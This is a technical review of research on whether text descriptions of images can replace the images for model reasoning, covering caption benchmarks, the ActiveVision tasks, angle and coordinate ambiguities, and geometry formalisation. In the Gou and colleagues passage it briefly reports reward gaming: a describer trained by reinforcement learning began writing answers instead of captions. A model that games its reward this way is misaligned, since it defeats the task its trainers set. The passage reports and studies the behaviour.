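Lengthening the captions from about 21 words to 317 raised scores by an average of 33.8 points, but lengthening them further to 471 words added only 0.35. Giving the models a list of the kinds of information to cover lowered scores in 23 of 25 categories, by 10.8 points on average, and the models tended to write only a few words per item. On documents, GPT-5 scored 90.0 when asked for a long caption and 72.4 when given the list.

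Answering questions from captions is also a good way to compare captioning models. In *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave one text-only reasoner captions from four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. On ViRL39K, a collection of reasoning problems with images, the reasoner scored 66.1% with captions from the 3-billion-parameter model, 70.4% with the 7-billion, 75.1% with the 32-billion and 75.3% with the 72-billion. The reasoner and the questions stayed the same, so the captions account for the nine-point difference. Scores levelled off between the two largest models, but this does not show that their captions were complete, because both may omit the same things and some of the remaining errors may be the reasoner's.

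### Comparing a model with its own description

In October 2026, Yang, Chen and colleagues reported a much smaller loss on other benchmarks in *Perception or Reasoning?*. They showed each model an image without the question and asked for a description "in exhaustive detail for someone who cannot see it", with a limit of 1,024 tokens. The same model then answered the question once from the image and once from its own description. The models were Qwen3-VL-2B, Qwen3-VL-4B, Llama-4-Scout-17B and Gemma-3-27B, and each answered 200 questions from each of 17 benchmarks. On average, they scored 0.1 to 3.4 points lower when using the description.

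Even GPT-5's captions had lowered scores on CaptionQA by 9.2 points. Much of the contrast probably comes from the questions. Common benchmarks often have only one or two questions per image, usually about its main content, while CaptionQA has about 50. Yang and colleagues' sample images include a two-row table of numbers and a rectangle with labelled sides, and a few sentences can describe either one completely.

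Using the same model to describe the image and to answer from it also makes the loss look smaller. A model leaves out of its description any detail it failed to see, but it could not have used that detail to answer from the image either. If it misreads a number on a chart, it may give the same wrong answer from the image and from the description, in which case the measured loss is zero.

A description from a stronger model can reveal such errors. In one example, Qwen3-VL-4B had to find where two lines crossed on an economic graph. It read the horizontal position as 500, which was the position of a third line. GPT-5.6-Luna, which had not seen the question, described both lines as passing through the point (400, 600). Given that description, Qwen3-VL-4B gave the correct answer, 400.

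Yang and colleagues turned this into a measurement called Perception and Reasoning Attribution (PARA). Let $F$ be the set of questions that a model answers wrongly from the image. $P$ contains those it gets right with the help of a description by a stronger model. $R$ contains those that a stronger model gets right from the weaker model's description, provided that the stronger model can also answer them from the image. The two results are shares of the original errors:

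$$\mathrm{PH}=\frac{|P|}{|F|},\qquad \mathrm{RH}=\frac{|R|}{|F|}$$

Averaged over the benchmarks, perceptual headroom (PH) was between 43% and 48% for the four models, and reasoning headroom (RH) was between 33% and 43%. The same question can count toward both. On MathVista, which contains mathematics problems with figures, PH was higher than RH for all four models. This agrees with an error analysis by Tu and colleagues, who attributed 51.3% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors on that benchmark to misperception.

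These shares are probably too high. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-Luna, supplied descriptions, and a question counted as recovered if either description led to a correct answer. Nine of the benchmarks are multiple choice, and two random guesses at a question with four options include the right answer 44% of the time. Even so, the results show that a small loss doesn't prove a description is complete. These models lost little by relying on their own descriptions, yet better descriptions corrected many of their errors.

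For some uses, a description can omit a lot without harm. In *Vision-Free Retrieval*, Ntinou, Xenos and colleagues (2025) searched for photographs by comparing each query only with machine-written descriptions. Their system matched and often beat search systems that use visual encoders. Most queries were captions or parts of captions, so they rarely depended on details that a good description would leave out.

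### Pictures that no short description can carry

A picture of scattered dots shows how much a description may have to contain. Suppose 20 dots lie at random on an image 1,024 pixels wide and 1,024 high. Each coordinate has 1,024 possible values and takes 10 bits, so each dot takes 20 bits and an ordered list of all the dots takes 400. If the order of the dots does not matter, the 20! possible orders of the list all describe the same picture, and the requirement falls to:

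$$400-\log_2(20!)\approx 400-61=339\ \text{bits}$$

A phrase such as "top left" places a dot in one quarter of the image, which supplies 2 of the 20 bits that specify its position. The 20 dots also form 190 pairs, and a question may be about any of them. If each quarter contains five dots, such phrases don't show which dot is further left in 90 of those pairs. A list of coordinates, which takes only 40 numbers, provides this information for all 190.

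In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) use the same example of 20 dots and 190 relations to explain the design of ActiveVision, their July 2026 benchmark. They wanted images that no single description could capture, so that a model would have to keep returning to the image as it reasoned. The benchmark has 17 tasks with five images each. In some, the model counts regions or tangled loops. In others, it follows a curve and lists the labels along it, or looks for shapes that match a template.

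A program first draws each picture with random positions, outlines and curves. An image generator then redraws it as a realistic scene with the same geometry, where loops might become ropes on driftwood. Three people averaged 96.1% on the test and took about half a minute per image. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the six models tested, with 10.6%, but got nothing right on 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%.

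More reasoning helped only a little. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from lowest to highest increased its score from 2.4% to 10.6%, at nearly a hundred times the cost. In counting tasks, the models missed a larger share of the items as the true number grew. When they had to list what a curve passed, they usually went wrong within the first two steps and never completed a list correctly.

Zhang and colleagues also tested coding agents, which could write and run their own image-processing programs. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 scored 24.7%, Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 37.6%, and Claude Code with Fable 5 scored 50.6%. Many of these programs in effect build a symbolic description of the image and calculate the answer from it, so they can also fail when the description is incomplete.

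One agent had to count the enclosed areas in a network of nodes and edges. For a connected network without crossings, this count equals the number of edges minus the number of nodes, plus one. The network had 77 edges and 68 nodes, which gives 10 areas. The agent's program left 10 edges and 12 nodes out of its description of the textured image, so the agent applied the correct formula to 67 edges and 56 nodes and answered 12.

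The very low scores on ActiveVision are compatible with the small losses that Yang and colleagues measured with PARA's descriptions, because their test compares a model's score from a description with its score from the image. A model that scores 10.6% from the image can lose at most 10.6 points by switching to a description, however poor the description. The choice of images also matters, because a few sentences can describe most of what a labelled rectangle shows but very little of a tangle of ropes. A small loss therefore needs a second check against people, a stronger describer or the true contents of the picture.

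ActiveVision also does not show that text cannot represent such images. The models in the main test were given the image itself, so their scores measure how well they used it, not how much a description would have lost. A program with a fixed random seed generated each picture's geometry, so the program and seed already specify that geometry exactly in text. A long list of coordinates could also record the curves as closely as needed. The claim that no single description can capture the images is reasonable for captions but too strong for text in general.

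In practice, the hard part is extracting an accurate list from a realistic image. Zhang and colleagues expect that better image descriptions may make the benchmark easier to solve from text, in which case the tasks would have to become harder.

### Writing the description for the question

A description can be much shorter if the describer knows the question. To find the leftmost of the 20 dots, for example, a reasoner needs only one pair of coordinates, or 20 bits instead of 339. But the next question may need a new description.

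*Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tried this on seven benchmarks of mathematical, scientific and logical problems with images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B described each image, and Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, answered the question from the description. At first, captions written for the question led to lower scores than ordinary captions, which Gou and colleagues attribute to the describer's extensive training on ordinary captions.

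Gou and colleagues then trained the describer by reinforcement learning. It wrote several captions for each question, a reasoner tried to answer from each one, and the describer received a reward for each caption that led to a correct answer. The describer soon began to write solutions instead of captions. To discourage this, they reduced the reward by 0.1 whenever a correct answer came from a text without a caption. After training, captions written for the question gave an average score of 53.2%, compared with 51.1% for ordinary captions with the same training.

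The full system improved on Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone by 11.2 points, but better captions account for only part of this:

| Set-up | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers from the image | 42.0 |
| It writes a caption and a tentative solution, and Qwen3-8B answers | 47.5 |
| The same, after training on solutions | 50.5 |
| The same, after further training on captions | 52.2 |
| The same, with the deduction for missing captions | 53.2 |

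Caption training added 2.7 points. Almost half of the total gain came from adding Qwen3-8B, before this training. The reasoner also received the describer's tentative solution, so the experiment does not show what a description could achieve by itself.

Qwen3-8B, the strongest of the three reasoners that Gou and colleagues tried during training, unexpectedly led to a final score of only 51.3%, while a weaker one led to the 53.2%. They suspect that a strong reasoner can often succeed with a short caption and so rewards the describer for leaving things out. If so, a test that uses a strong reader may also miss some omissions.

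### Letting the reasoner ask for more

Even a description written for a specific question may omit details needed to answer it. *SeeingEye* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the reasoning model request more information. A small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, receives the question and describes the image. It can crop the image, read text in it, or divide it into a 4 × 4 grid and describe selected cells more closely. The text-only Qwen3-8B then either answers or specifies what is missing, for up to three rounds in total.

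In one example, the question was about an animal on a poster, but the first description mentioned only a church building. The describer flagged this as insufficient, used the grid to find the poster, and added that it showed a person holding a dove. The reasoner could then answer in the first round.

On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images, the system scored 60.8%, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone scored 48.3%. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 51.6% in a single run and 60.7% with the best of three runs, using similar resources to the two small models. On OCRBench v2, which tests reading text in images, the system scored 34.0% and Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone scored 33.3%. The gain was much larger on questions that required knowledge and reasoning, which suggests that the added reasoner contributed more than the improved description.

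The evidence for repeated requests is also uncertain. On the vision version of MMMU-Pro, a harder successor to MMMU, Zhang and colleagues report 34.2% with one round, 36.8% with two and 44.6% with three. But their main results list 44.6% as the score on the standard version and 33.3% on the vision version. If the main results are correct, three rounds did no better than one.

A reasoner will also request more detail only if it detects that something is missing. A description that calls a semicircle an ellipse looks complete, so nothing in it would prompt a request.

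## Ambiguous references and unstated drawing conventions

Even a complete description can be insufficient to answer a question that relies on a convention for reading drawings. The main example from Wang and colleagues is a drawing of an angle. A viewer takes the shared point as the vertex, but a list of undirected segments doesn't specify which angle is meant.

### Which angle is "this angle"?

Suppose the list contains two segments, with positions in pixels from the top left corner:

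- (100, 300) to (200, 300)
- (100, 300) to (150, 213)

The angle $\theta$ between two directions $u$ and $v$ follows from:

$$\cos\theta=\frac{u\cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

The two segments share an endpoint at (100, 300). Subtracting this point from the other two endpoints gives $u=(100,0)$ and $v=(50,-87)$. Then $u\cdot v$ is 5,000 and the lengths are 100 and about 100.3, so $\cos\theta$ is about 0.498. The angle is therefore about 60 degrees, so the answer is "acute".

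If the second segment is read in reverse, from (150, 213) to (100, 300), its direction becomes (−50, 87), the product becomes −5,000, and the angle becomes about 120 degrees. The answer changes to "obtuse", although the drawing is the same. Reversing both segments gives 60 degrees again, so each answer follows from two of the four possible readings.

A simple program might subtract the first endpoint of each segment from the second, so its answer would depend on the order in which the tracing software happened to write the endpoints. The usual formula for comparing the slopes of two lines always returns the smaller angle, so it would label every obtuse angle acute.

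The coordinates are enough for a reader who knows the convention. The segments meet only at their ends, and the 120-degree angle appears only if one extends a segment beyond the shared point. Finding that point and measuring each segment's direction from it always gives the viewer's answer.

Tracing errors make the shared point harder to find. If the second segment is traced as (101, 298) to (150, 213), the angle is still 60 degrees, but a program that looks for identical endpoints finds no vertex. If its first endpoint is traced at (99, 302), the two segments cross just inside the end of the first one, and a crossing has angles of both 60 and 120 degrees. A small tolerance fixes both cases, because the two nearest ends are about 2 pixels apart and all other pairs are about 100 apart. But in a crowded drawing, the same tolerance could join lines meant to be separate.

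### What the angle scores measure

On Wang and colleagues' angle task, the models of 2023 and 2024 scored as follows:

| Model | Input | Correct, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | image | 58 |
| GPT-4o | image | 63 |
| GPT-4 | description | 89 |
| GPT-4 with a code tool | description | 73 |
| GPT-4V | image and description | 55 |
| GPT-4o | image and description | 90 |

These scores do not measure how much ambiguity hurts performance, because the prompt for the description already included a rule for identifying angles. If the list contains a path from A to B to C, B is the vertex and the angle is the one between BA and BC. Wang and colleagues report no run without the rule. The rule covers only paths, so the angle remains undefined if the translator writes two separate line segments.

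The prompts also differed in how they asked for the answer. The image prompt asked the model to answer "Acute" or "Obtuse", which invites a one-word reply. The description prompt required a final answer in a set format and left room for reasoning before it. This difference may explain some of the 26-point gap between GPT-4o with the image and GPT-4 with the description.

The code tool lowered GPT-4's score by 16 points, and Wang and colleagues do not explain why. A program has to choose a direction for each segment, so reversed segments may have contributed to the drop, but the published results contain no breakdown that could confirm this.

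The evidence that ambiguity causes errors is qualitative. Wang and colleagues don't report how many of the wrong answers they inspected were due to ambiguity. They had also made some prompts more precise to prevent such errors, so the remaining errors don't show how often the original wording would fail. A simple, direct test would be to ask the question with and without the rule, using the same descriptions, and to reverse the endpoints of some segments to see whether the answers change.

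One of their preliminary experiments suggests that the convention was not the only obstacle. GPT-4 scored 47% at classifying angles from raw SVG without special training, and Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5, scored 70% after fine-tuning on the task. The answers in its training data should have taught Vicuna which angle to report, but it still got 30% wrong, versus 1% when it compared lengths.

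Access to the picture does not guarantee a correct answer. In *Tri-Bench* (2025), four vision-language models classified triangles in images. They correctly classified 85.69% of the acute triangles but only 1.88% of the right-angled ones, which suggests that they tended to choose the most common class. A model with that tendency would do well on acute angles even if it had not identified the vertex.

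### Which way the axes run

Image software usually counts y downwards from the top, while school geometry counts it upwards. In the example, the point (150, 213) is above (100, 300) on the screen because its y is smaller. A reader who assumes the school convention flips the drawing vertically. The angle is still 60 degrees, so "acute" remains correct, but the angle opens downwards and the turn from the first line to the second changes from anticlockwise to clockwise. VDLM's prompts therefore specify that (0, 0) is the top left corner.

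The order of the two numbers in a position can also be confusing. Pixel positions give the horizontal number first, whereas table cells usually give the row first. If cells are 100 pixels wide and high, the pixel (150, 50) lies in cell (0, 1). VDLM's maze prompt uses both orders and defines each. It also defines separate lists for vertical and horizontal connections between cells.

Even so, GPT-4 appears to have mixed up the two directions in the maze solution that Wang and colleagues print in full. It recorded that the two cells in the top row were not connected, then moved directly from one to the other. Its path matches its notes only if the two lists are swapped.

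*Grid Spatial Understanding* (Sidhu and Hockenmaier, 2026) tests frames of reference without pictures. Models received routes as lists of grid positions and had to convert them into instructions such as "right 2, forward 1". In one version, "forward" always meant increasing y. In the other, directions turned with the traveller, so after a right turn "forward" meant increasing x. Qwen2.5-72B scored 100% with fixed directions and 47% when directions turned with the traveller, GPT-4o scored 89% and 67%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 100% on both.

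Turning directions add the step of tracking the heading. But in their written reasoning, larger models also worked out the new heading and then went back to the fixed axes. *SPACENUM* (2026) describes a similar habit in models given images. Its tasks define a coordinate system using reference objects, but models often treated an object on the left of the image as having a smaller x.

### Stating the coordinate system

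Simply explaining the coordinates may not help much. Frontera Del Valle (2026), in *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models*, showed Qwen3-VL-4B 200 photographs and asked where a named object was. The model chose from nine locations, and only the way of writing them changed:

| Locations written as | Correct, % |
|---|---|
| English names | 68.5 |
| coordinates from 0 to 999 | 59.5 |
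| pixel coordinates | 20.0 |

The prompt with pixel coordinates stated the image's size and the directions of its axes, so fully defining the coordinates was not enough. Qwen3-VL's developers describe a coordinate system that runs from 0 to 1,000, which probably explains why the second format worked. That format barely helped InternVL3-2B, which scored 19.0% with it and 13.5% with pixels. Guessing would give 11.1%. GPT-4o did about as well with coordinates as with names.

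Coordinates reduced accuracy only slightly when they were part of the question. Asked which object was at a given position, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 92.5% when the position was given in pixels and 96.0% when it was named in English. This is encouraging for symbolic descriptions, which supply coordinates as input. However, the model had to match one position to a photograph, not calculate with a list of positions.

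A scale from 0 to 999 also distorts shapes unless the image is square, because it stretches the two axes by different amounts. For example, a picture 400 pixels wide and 800 high might contain a 60-degree angle opening straight upwards, with rays in the directions (50, −87) and (−50, −87). The new scale stretches horizontal distances twice as much as vertical ones, so the angle becomes about 98 degrees, and a model using these numbers directly would classify it as obtuse. The description must therefore include the original image's width and height, and the model must undo the stretching before it measures anything.

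Naming grid cells as a spreadsheet does avoids the question of which coordinate comes first. Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues (2026), in *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*, compared such names with pairs of numbers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B to find routes on small maps and tested it on larger ones. When the model tracked its position at each step, it solved 88% of the larger maps with either notation. When it also explained each move in words, it solved 92% with number pairs and 84% with spreadsheet-style names.

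In a harder test, with longer distances on maps of a fixed size, names were 18 points better without the explanations and 21 points worse with them. Neither system was consistently better, and the model had a chance to learn both during fine-tuning. Labels can also be put on the picture itself, which raised one model's accuracy at locating cells from 23.3% to 75.4% in *Lost in the Grid* (2026).

### What counts as inside, and what a colour marks

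The word "inside" also depends on conventions. In the earlier picture of a triangle with corners at (15, 75), (75, 75) and (15, 15), a dot at (30, 60) would be inside. But if tracing software has turned the outline into a thin closed band, a program that tests whether the dot lies within the traced shape will return "no", because it checks only whether the dot is on the inked line.

Outlines that cross themselves are also ambiguous. A five-pointed star drawn in a single stroke has a pentagon in the middle, which SVG can either fill or leave empty, depending on which of its two fill rules applies. The image shows whether the pentagon is filled, but a reader who has only the five points can't tell without knowing the rule.

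Other terms, such as "touching", need a numerical limit. In their prompts for pictures of shapes in boxes, Wang and colleagues count an object as touching a wall if it is very close, for example within 10 pixels. Their 5% allowance for comparing lengths has a similar purpose, because a viewer accepts two lines as equal when they differ by one pixel, but in a strict calculation they are unequal.

Colours can carry instructions that disappear in a table. The network drawings in the study by Javadov and colleagues use colour to mark the source, where the flow starts, and the sink, where it ends. The corresponding table of connections has no place for these marks. A small example shows how much depends on them:

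```
0 4 2
0 0 3
0 0 0
```

If the nodes are numbered 0, 1 and 2, and the entry in row i and column j is the capacity of the connection from i to j, the maximum flow from node 0 to node 2 is 5, with 2 units going directly and 3 through node 1. If node 1 is the sink instead, the maximum is 4. If a reader takes the rows as destinations and the columns as origins, the maximum flow from node 0 to node 2 is 0.

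Javadov and colleagues therefore name the source and sink nodes in the prompt and explain the table's entries. The original prompt in *IsoBench* (2024), the benchmark that supplied these problems, also lists the source and sink next to the table. So the lack of source and sink marks in the table does not explain why models scored differently with the table and the drawing.

### Wording that settles the question

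For the two segments, a few extra words are enough:

```
A = (200, 300), B = (100, 300), C = (150, 213)
ray from B through A
ray from B through C
Is angle ABC acute or obtuse?
```

Naming the vertex removes the ambiguity and the problem of endpoints that narrowly miss each other. But a program or person must first decide that two nearby endpoints are the same point, and the final description won't show if that decision was wrong. Names may also be insufficient if the question is imprecise, since six rays from one point form 15 pairs, each with its own angle.

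A wrong name can reduce accuracy more than a missing one. Frontera Del Valle added English names to the pixel coordinates, which raised accuracy from 20.0% to 39.0%. When the names were deliberately paired with the wrong coordinates, the model chose the option with the correct name 25% of the time and the one with the correct coordinates 16% of the time, so much of the improvement probably came from the names. With coordinates from 0 to 999, however, the model chose the correct coordinates in 45% of cases and the correct name in only 14%.

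Ordered rays take less text, but every program that handles the description has to preserve the order. A PVD path provides the order without extra labels, because the vertex is the middle of three points. This fails when three lines leave the same point, because a single path cannot include all three without retracing one.

A precise question needs no change to the description, but whoever writes the question must know the task and foresee how a reader could misunderstand it. Wang and colleagues wrote separate instructions for several of their tasks, but such instructions can do more than state a convention. Their maze prompt for the description lists three steps for solving the maze, and their prompt for the image doesn't, so comparing results from the two prompts also measures how much those steps help.

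### Asking the user

When the wording has several possible readings, the system can ask the user which one is right. Current models rarely do this unprompted. *AQuA* (Jang and Kim, 2026) tests several models on ambiguous questions about photographs, such as one about "this furniture" in a room full of furniture. On 900 highly ambiguous questions, GPT-5 asked for clarification 0.78% of the time. A prompt explaining when to ask raised GPT-5's rate to 4.78% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's from 0.89% to 46.11%.

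Training had a larger effect. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters asked for clarification on 86.33% of these questions after training on similar examples. In a separate test with 100 questions, this model answered 80% correctly after one clarifying hint, and a second trained model answered 73% correctly. Jang and Kim give no scores for the same questions without the hint, so the hint's effect is unknown. The results may not carry over to diagrams, where the ambiguity is often about a drawing convention rather than which visible object is meant.

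Relying on a model to report that its input is inadequate is also risky. In the network task of Javadov and colleagues, models called the table or the drawing insufficient at a median rate of 0%, yet adding the other form changed a median of 34.4% of their answers. Either form did contain enough information, but the models gave almost no warning that they might have misread it.

Clarifying questions take the user's time, and vague ones waste some of it. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask* (2025) trained a model to suggest a likely meaning in its question, and human raters found its questions clearer and more reasonable than those of GPT-4V and GPT-4o. For the two segments, such a question might be "Do you mean the angle where the two lines meet?"

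If there are only two or three plausible meanings, Jang and Kim recommend answering for each one instead of asking which is meant. A system could reply that the two segments meet at about 60 degrees, which is acute, and that extending one segment past their shared point would make an obtuse angle of about 120 degrees.

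## Recovering constraints that the drawing shows and the text omits

A list of coordinates gives the positions of a drawing's parts but not the intended relations between them. If two sides differ by a third of a pixel, they may be equal sides whose coordinates were rounded by software, or they may really be unequal. Someone reading the list needs a rule to choose between these explanations, which a viewer of the drawing usually does at a glance.

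### A rhombus in whole pixels

Suppose a description gives the corners of a quadrilateral as A (0, 0), B (100, 0), C (150, 87) and D (50, 87). Its sides are:

$$AB=CD=100,\qquad BC=DA=\sqrt{50^2+87^2}\approx 100.3$$

A viewer sees a rhombus, but a program that checks whether all four sides are exactly equal rejects it, probably because the description rounds coordinates to whole pixels. A rhombus with 100-pixel sides and a 60-degree angle is 86.6 pixels high. The same strict test still finds a parallelogram, because opposite sides have identical coordinate differences.

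A tolerance solves this problem, but it can also treat unequal sides as equal. The 5% allowance that Wang and colleagues used for comparing two lines accepts the rhombus, but it also accepts a parallelogram with corners at (0, 0), (100, 0), (152, 90) and (52, 90), whose sides are 100 and 103.9.

A better limit comes from the size of the rounding error. Rounding moves each coordinate by at most half a pixel and each corner by at most 0.71 pixels, so it changes the length of a side by at most 1.41 pixels. Two equal sides can therefore differ by up to 2.8 pixels after rounding. This limit accepts the rhombus and rejects the other figure. It is 2.8% of a 100-pixel side but 14% of a 20-pixel side, so no fixed percentage suits all sizes. Tracing software adds its own errors, so its output needs a wider limit.

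Even the best limit cannot recover what the designer meant. A parallelogram drawn with its upper corners at exactly (150, 87) and (50, 87) has unequal sides but produces the same list as the rounded rhombus. Telling them apart requires other information, such as a label, the problem text or the program that made the drawing.

Programs of this kind generate Geoclidean, a dataset of geometric concepts. A program can draw two circles, each centred on one of two points and passing through the other, and define a third point as one of the points where the circles cross. The three points then form an equilateral triangle wherever the program puts the first two. A description traced from the pixels contains only the positions of the three points.

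### Noticing a relation that nobody asked about

Wang and colleagues tested VDLM on a task from Geoclidean in which the model had to decide whether a third figure showed the same concept as two examples. In one item, the examples were rhombuses and the third figure was a quadrilateral without four equal sides. GPT-4 recognized all three as quadrilaterals but missed the difference.

The prompt had asked for constraints on lengths, angles and positions, without naming the one that mattered. When a question did name the relation, as in the length comparison task, GPT-4 scored 95% from the same kind of description. Its accuracy on Geoclidean was much lower, and guessing would give 50%:

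| Model | Input | Correct, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | image | 64 |
| GPT-4o | image | 71 |
| GPT-4 | description | 63 |
| GPT-4 with a code tool | description | 64 |
| GPT-4V | image and description | 69 |
| GPT-4o | image and description | 71 |

With only 100 items, gaps of five to eight points could be chance. The code tool made almost no difference, which is still informative. A program can compare four side lengths in one line, but only if the model includes that comparison in the code. Some errors also came from descriptions that had lost an exact alignment, so the scores do not measure the rhombus problem alone.

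### Free rides and accidental facts

People who work with diagrams often notice such relations without looking for them. A fact that becomes visible because someone has drawn other facts is called a "free ride". The term comes from *Surrogate reasoning* (Barwise and Shimojima, 1995), which studied how external aids such as diagrams take over part of a reasoner's work.

Suppose all the squares in a collection are red and no red shape is large. One can draw a circle for the squares inside a circle for the red shapes, and a circle for the large shapes that doesn't overlap the red one. The drawing also shows that no square is large, without anything being added to it. Someone who reads only the two statements has to infer this.

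Likewise, anyone who draws a rhombus with its diagonals can see that they cross at right angles. A reader who has only the rounded coordinates above has to calculate the angle, which comes out at about 89.8 degrees, and then decide that it was meant to be 90.

In *What Makes an Effective Representation of Information*, Stapleton, Jamnik and Shimojima generalized the idea to "observational advantages", facts that a reader can observe in one representation but must infer from another. A diagram can have these even if nobody made it by translating the text. *Evaluating Free Rides and Observational Advantages in Set Visualizations* tested whether free rides and observational advantages help people use diagrams of sets. Both improved performance with Euler diagrams (circles like those in the example) and linear diagrams, but the result for free rides was less favourable with Venn diagrams. This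 evidence covers only human readers.

A drawing can also show properties that the problem does not specify, which Shimojima (2015), in *Semantic Properties of Diagrams and Their Cognitive Potentials*, treats as "over-specificity". A sentence can mention a parallelogram without giving its side lengths, but a drawing has to give the sides some length. If the illustrator happens to make them equal, the figure looks like a rhombus, and the coordinates above would support the false conclusion that it must be one. Using the equality would be a mistake in such a textbook problem, unlike in the Geoclidean item, where the mistake was ignoring it.

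Searching the coordinates for every possible relation increases this risk. Seven points can define 21 segments, which form 210 pairs. If one unrelated pair in 50 matched in length within the tolerance by chance, the search would report about four false equalities.

One remedy is to trust a drawing only for some kinds of fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Diagrams and Diagrammatical Reasoning* (2001, revised 2025) reports that Larvor, using a study of Euclid's practice, proposed a condition for rigorous proofs with diagrams, which is that they take no metrical information from the diagram. Under this condition, a reader may take from the figure that one point lies between two others, but needs a stated reason to treat two lengths as equal.

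### From pixels to stated relations

Systems that solve geometry problems often write the relations out, so that later steps no longer depend on measurement. Many use a notation from Inter-GPS, a solver from 2021. In that style, the rhombus becomes:

```
Quadrilateral(A,B,C,D)
Equals(Line(A,B),Line(B,C))
Equals(Line(B,C),Line(C,D))
Equals(Line(C,D),Line(D,A))
```

The text contains no coordinates and needs no tolerance, but a system still has to determine whether its statements are true of the drawing. *From Symbolic Perception to Logical Deduction* (Dai, Cabral and colleagues, 2026) does this in several steps. A detection network finds line segments, and a program merges overlapping detections. The Hough transform, a standard method for finding curves, locates the circles. The program then places points where lines and circles meet.

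Another network finds labels and symbols, such as angle marks, and a text recognizer reads the labels. Each symbol $s$ goes to the nearest element $p$ that it could describe:

$$g(s)=\arg\min_{p\in P,\ (s,p)\in F} d(s,p)$$

Here $P$ is the set of points, lines, circles and angles, $d$ is the distance in the image, and $F$ lists the permitted combinations. For example, the label "10°" can belong to an angle or an arc but not to a line. The program then derives larger relations, such as the order of several points along a line or the set of points on one circle.

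Dai and colleagues treat the figure as a sketch that may mislead, so the text takes precedence where the two disagree. If the text mentions a rectangle ABCD, the system adds its parallel and perpendicular sides, even if they are drawn inaccurately. Dai and colleagues also give the language model the points' pixel coordinates, but instruct it in the prompt to use them only to judge position and never to calculate.

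This parser found all the tested relations in 81 of 105 problems from 2025 Chinese school examinations, compared with 23 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Final answers improved less. On an earlier set, DeepSeek-R1 scored 67.9% from the problem text alone and 74.3% with the extracted relations and some facts that a theorem program derived from them. Most of those problems evidently did not require information that only the figure showed.

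Extraction quality matters more when the figure supplies most of the facts. Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Multi-Agents Solve Better Than Single?*, had various models write relations for Geometry3K, a collection of school problems with diagrams. Qwen3-8B then tried to solve the problems without seeing the images. It solved 42.3% with relations from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 61.2% with those from the 32-billion-parameter version, and 79.5% with those from Gemini 2.0 Flash. A problem counted as solved if any of three attempts was correct.

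### How much the text leaves to the figure

*Verifiable Geometry Problem Solving* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) sorts the 601 test problems of Geometry3K by comparing the points named in the text with those in the diagram. The text names every point in "text-complete" problems and only some of them in "diagram-augmented" problems. The remaining problems form the "cross-modal mismatch" group, which includes questions such as "Find the area of the figure".

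Their system trains a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-2B, to write formal statements. A symbolic solver, a program that applies fixed theorems, then derives the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at three stages of development:

| Problems | Number | Share, % | Trained on examples | With solver feedback in training | With repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-complete | 142 | 23.6 | 87.2 | 90.8 | 94.3 |
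| Diagram-augmented | 262 | 43.6 | 73.7 | 77.1 | 84.3 |
| Mismatch | 197 | 32.8 | 67.2 | 74.8 | 77.7 |
| All | 601 | 100 | 74.9 | 79.5 | 84.5 |

In about three quarters of the problems, the text leaves at least one point unnamed. Accuracy was lower on these problems at every stage, although they may also be harder in other ways.

The term "text-complete" is misleading because it refers only to the names of points, not to the relations between them. One example describes a circle O with a radius of 13 inches and a radius OB perpendicular to a 24-inch chord CD, and asks for the length of OX. The text never says where X is, so no solver could work out the answer from the text alone. The figure shows that X is where OB crosses CD. OX is therefore one leg of a right triangle whose hypotenuse is 13 inches and whose other leg is 12 inches, half the chord, so OX is 5 inches.

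### Stating what the words leave out

The text omits some relations because readers supply them by convention. *Euclean (2026)* describes a system that translates geometry problems into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The system reads only the text, so it has to reconstruct what a figure would have shown.

The phrase "D lies on BC" could refer to the segment between B and C or to the whole line through them. For the segment, the system writes `Sbtw ℝ B D C`, which means that D is strictly between the other two points:

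$$D=B+t\,(C-B),\qquad 0<t<1$$

The strict inequalities exclude the cases where D coincides with B or C. For "triangle ABC", the system adds `AffineIndependent ℝ ![A, B, C]`, which requires that the three points do not lie on one line, so the triangle cannot collapse into a segment. It adds similar non-degeneracy conditions for "line AB", where A and B must differ, and for circles, whose radius must be positive.

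The language model first sketches an informal proof to choose between possible readings. If the proof adds the areas of triangles ABP and ACP to get the area of ABC, then P must be between B and C, and the model writes that condition into the formal statement.

The order of points can determine the answer. In one competition problem, HOW, BOW and DAH are equilateral triangles, WO is 7 and AH is 2. The points D, A and B lie on a line in that order, and the question is the length of BA. H and B are on opposite sides of OW, so HB is 7√3. The angle HAB is 120 degrees, and the law of cosines gives:

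$$BA^2+2\,BA+4=147,\qquad BA=11$$

If D were between A and B, the angle would be 60 degrees, the sign of the middle term would change, and BA would be 13. Here the problem text states the order of the points, and the system preserved it. The system also added a non-degeneracy condition for each triangle. This is harmless but unnecessary, because a triangle with three sides of length 7 cannot be flat.

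An added condition that is too strong excludes cases that the problem allows, as when it requires D and B to be distinct but the problem lets them coincide. A missing condition can make the statement false.

### Repair after a rejection

One advantage of formal statements over ordinary descriptions is that a program can reject them and give a reason. In the system of Li and colleagues, the parser and solver report problems such as a missing point, a relation with the wrong kind of argument, or a contradiction, and the model then rewrites the statement at most twice. These rewrites raised overall accuracy from 79.5% to 84.5%. The gain was 7.2 points on diagram-augmented problems but only 2.9 on the mismatch group, perhaps because a solver can detect a missing point more easily than a misunderstood figure.

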